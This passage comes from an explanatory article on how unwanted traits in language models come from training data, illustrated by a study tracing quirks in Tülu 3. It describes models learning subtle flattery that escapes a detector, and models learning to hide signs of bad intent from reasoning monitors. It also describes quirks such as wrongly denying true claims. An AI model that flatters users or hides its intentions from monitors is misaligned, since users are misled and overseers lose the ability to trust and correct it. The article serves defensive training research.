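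More recent experiments have tested blocks in larger models, though often for a different purpose. The drift penalty that Yanagisawa and colleagues used against animal preferences acted as a block of this kind, and it only slightly reduced the students' progress in maths. But it restrained many changes at once, so it was a less precise test than penalising a single pattern.

### Quirks from separate batches of data

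*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) combined several kinds of test to explain strange behaviour in chatbots. For example, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Claude Opus 4.5 treated a message about a child locked in a room as a riddle.

Murray and colleagues blame the way developers assemble training data. Each chunk of data teaches one behaviour, such as writing code or correcting false claims, but it can also have incidental features, such as formal wording or a particular question format. If those features are rare elsewhere in the data, the model may learn to produce the behaviour when they appear.

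To find such failures, the researchers had a language model write prompts with various combinations of features, scored the responses and concentrated on the features that led to the worst ones. In one search, they looked for answers that wrongly contradicted the user. Of the 75 results they kept for each model, 52 per cent were real failures for Haiku 4.5, 23 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 9 per cent for Opus 4.5. Because the researchers were searching for failures, these figures are little evidence of how often ordinary users would see one. But many of the prompts still failed when the researchers reworded them and sampled new answers, so the failures were not flukes.

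The training data for those models are private, so Murray and colleagues looked for causes in Tülu 3, whose developers have published all its data. Their tracing method starts from a failed response, finds the 1,000 most similar response features in the training data, and counts which features the matching prompts share.

Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code in response to formal vocabulary, even when the user hadn't asked for code. The word "elucidate", for example, appears about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85 per cent of those uses are in one coding dataset. The model also sometimes wrote that Ai2, its own developer, had made other companies' chatbots. Only 220 of its roughly 940,000 training examples were about its identity.

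Such a match is only a correlation, so the researchers also changed the prompts. One of Tülu 3's maths datasets often used LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and 65 per cent of the dataset's answers called a Python tool for algebra. Tülu 3 has no access to the tool and may invent its output. When the researchers added LaTeX to maths questions without changing their meaning, the model called the tool 50 per cent more often and got more answers wrong.

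This quirk survived reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct maths answers. It seems to have lowered the reward on these questions, so a reward for correctness cannot explain why the final model had it. It was left over from supervised fine-tuning, where imitating the tool calls improved the measured objective.

A similar test changed the style of 1,500 reasoning questions to match the training data that had taught Tülu 3 to give very short answers. Its responses became 70 per cent shorter on average, and its accuracy fell by 14 per cent. Another model, Qwen2-7B, barely changed, which makes it unlikely that the new style was simply harder to understand.

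Tülu 3's training data included about 250 questions with false premises, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", each paired with an answer rejecting the premise. The trained model also rejected true premises in similar questions, denying that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod.

Murray and colleagues retrained the model with different numbers of these examples. Using fewer of them (a removal test) reduced the false denials. So did adding questions in the same form whose claims were true, which is a decorrelation test because it breaks the link between the form of a question and the need to reject its claim. The models still rejected more than 90 per cent of false claims in all conditions, so their ability to reject false claims did not depend on the false denials.

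Every original question in this form contained a false claim, so the objective rewarded a model equally for checking the claim or for rejecting everything in that form. Calling the habit of rejection a byproduct would therefore be too simple. The fault appeared only when a new situation made the two rules lead to different behaviour, as with the CoinRun agent, which ran to the end of the level whether or not the coin was there.

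The researchers also left out the larger dataset containing these questions, about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users. The general rate of denials fell, which suggests that different batches had reinforced each other. A developer who tested removing only the 250 questions would have missed part of the cause. The retraining did not include reinforcement learning, which in preliminary tests weakened some quirks and strengthened others.

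### Separating a trait from what carries it

If a trait came along with something useful, developers will want to remove it and keep the rest. The simplest way is to filter the training data, as OpenAI did with creature words. A filter works best if the trait has an obvious sign, but even then it can remove too much. OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so deleting every example that contained the word would have lost good data. A filter can also remove too little, since training on number sequences can transmit a preference for owls even when the text never mentions them.

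Adding data can be better than removing it. The questions about real inventors taught Tülu 3 when to accept a claim, while keeping the examples that taught it to reject false ones. Inoculation prompting also keeps the training answers but changes what they imply. However, developers can balance the data only after working out which features the model has linked.

Another approach, called concept ablation, works on the network's internal activity during fine-tuning. Developers first find a direction v that represents the unwanted trait. At every training step, the software then removes that direction from the activity h:

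$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\,v$$

While this direction is ablated during training, strengthening the trait along it doesn't affect the output and so can't reduce the loss. The updates have to reduce the loss in some other way. After training, developers turn the ablation off and use the network normally.

In the earlier example of insecure code, ordinary training relied mostly on a parameter that made the model harmful in general, and only slightly on one that affected nothing but the code. If ablation cancels the effect of the general parameter, training can rely only on the narrow one. The model then learns to write insecure code without becoming harmful in general, but each training step achieves only a seventeenth as much as before.

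An ablated run is also a blocking test. If it eventually reaches the same loss as an ordinary run, the model did not need the trait to learn the task. But the method depends on finding the right direction. Training can still strengthen the trait if the network also represents it elsewhere, and the model may lose some of its abilities if the direction also carries useful information.

Developers who use reinforcement learning can instead subtract a penalty for the trait from the reward. With d for the score that a detector gives an answer, and λ for the strength of the penalty, the new reward is

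$$r'(x, a) = r(x, a) - \lambda\, d(x, a)$$

The detector is now part of the measured objective, where it serves as a proxy for the absence of the trait, so Goodhart's law applies to the penalty as much as to the original reward. Training can lower the detector's score either by making the trait rarer or by favouring forms of the trait that the detector misses.

How much this matters depends on whether the trait was rewarded. Suppose a reward model scores a good plain answer 1.0 and adds 0.2 for flattery, obvious or subtle. The developers subtract 0.5 whenever a detector finds flattery, but the detector recognises only the obvious kind.

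| Answer | Reward if flattery earns 0.2 | After the penalty | Reward if flattery earns nothing | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Obvious flattery | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Subtle flattery | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If the reward model rewards flattery, subtle flattery earns the most once the penalty is added, and the developers get a model whose flattery is harder to notice. If flattery was only a byproduct, the penalty discourages the obvious kind, and the subtle kind earns no more reward than a plain answer. Subtle flattery could still spread if it happened to accompany correct answers, but training would not reward the flattery itself.

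A penalty is therefore safer for a byproduct than for a trait that the reward favours. Developers should run an editing test before adding a penalty. If the test shows that the reward model gives flattery higher scores, they should correct the reward model, because a penalty would leave that incentive in place.

A penalty also makes the detector less useful for monitoring, since the model may lower its score by learning to avoid detection rather than by flattering less. Mowshowitz warns of a similar problem with a model's written reasoning, which developers read for signs of bad intentions. If they train the model on what they see there, it may learn to keep those signs out of its reasoning while behaving just as badly. He notes that about 0.1 per cent of training episodes for Opus 4.8 accidentally applied this kind of pressure.

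Developers who penalise a trait during training need at least one measure of it that training does not use, such as a different detector or a sample of answers read by people. If flattery falls steeply on the training detector but not on the independent measure, the model has probably learned to flatter in ways the detector misses.
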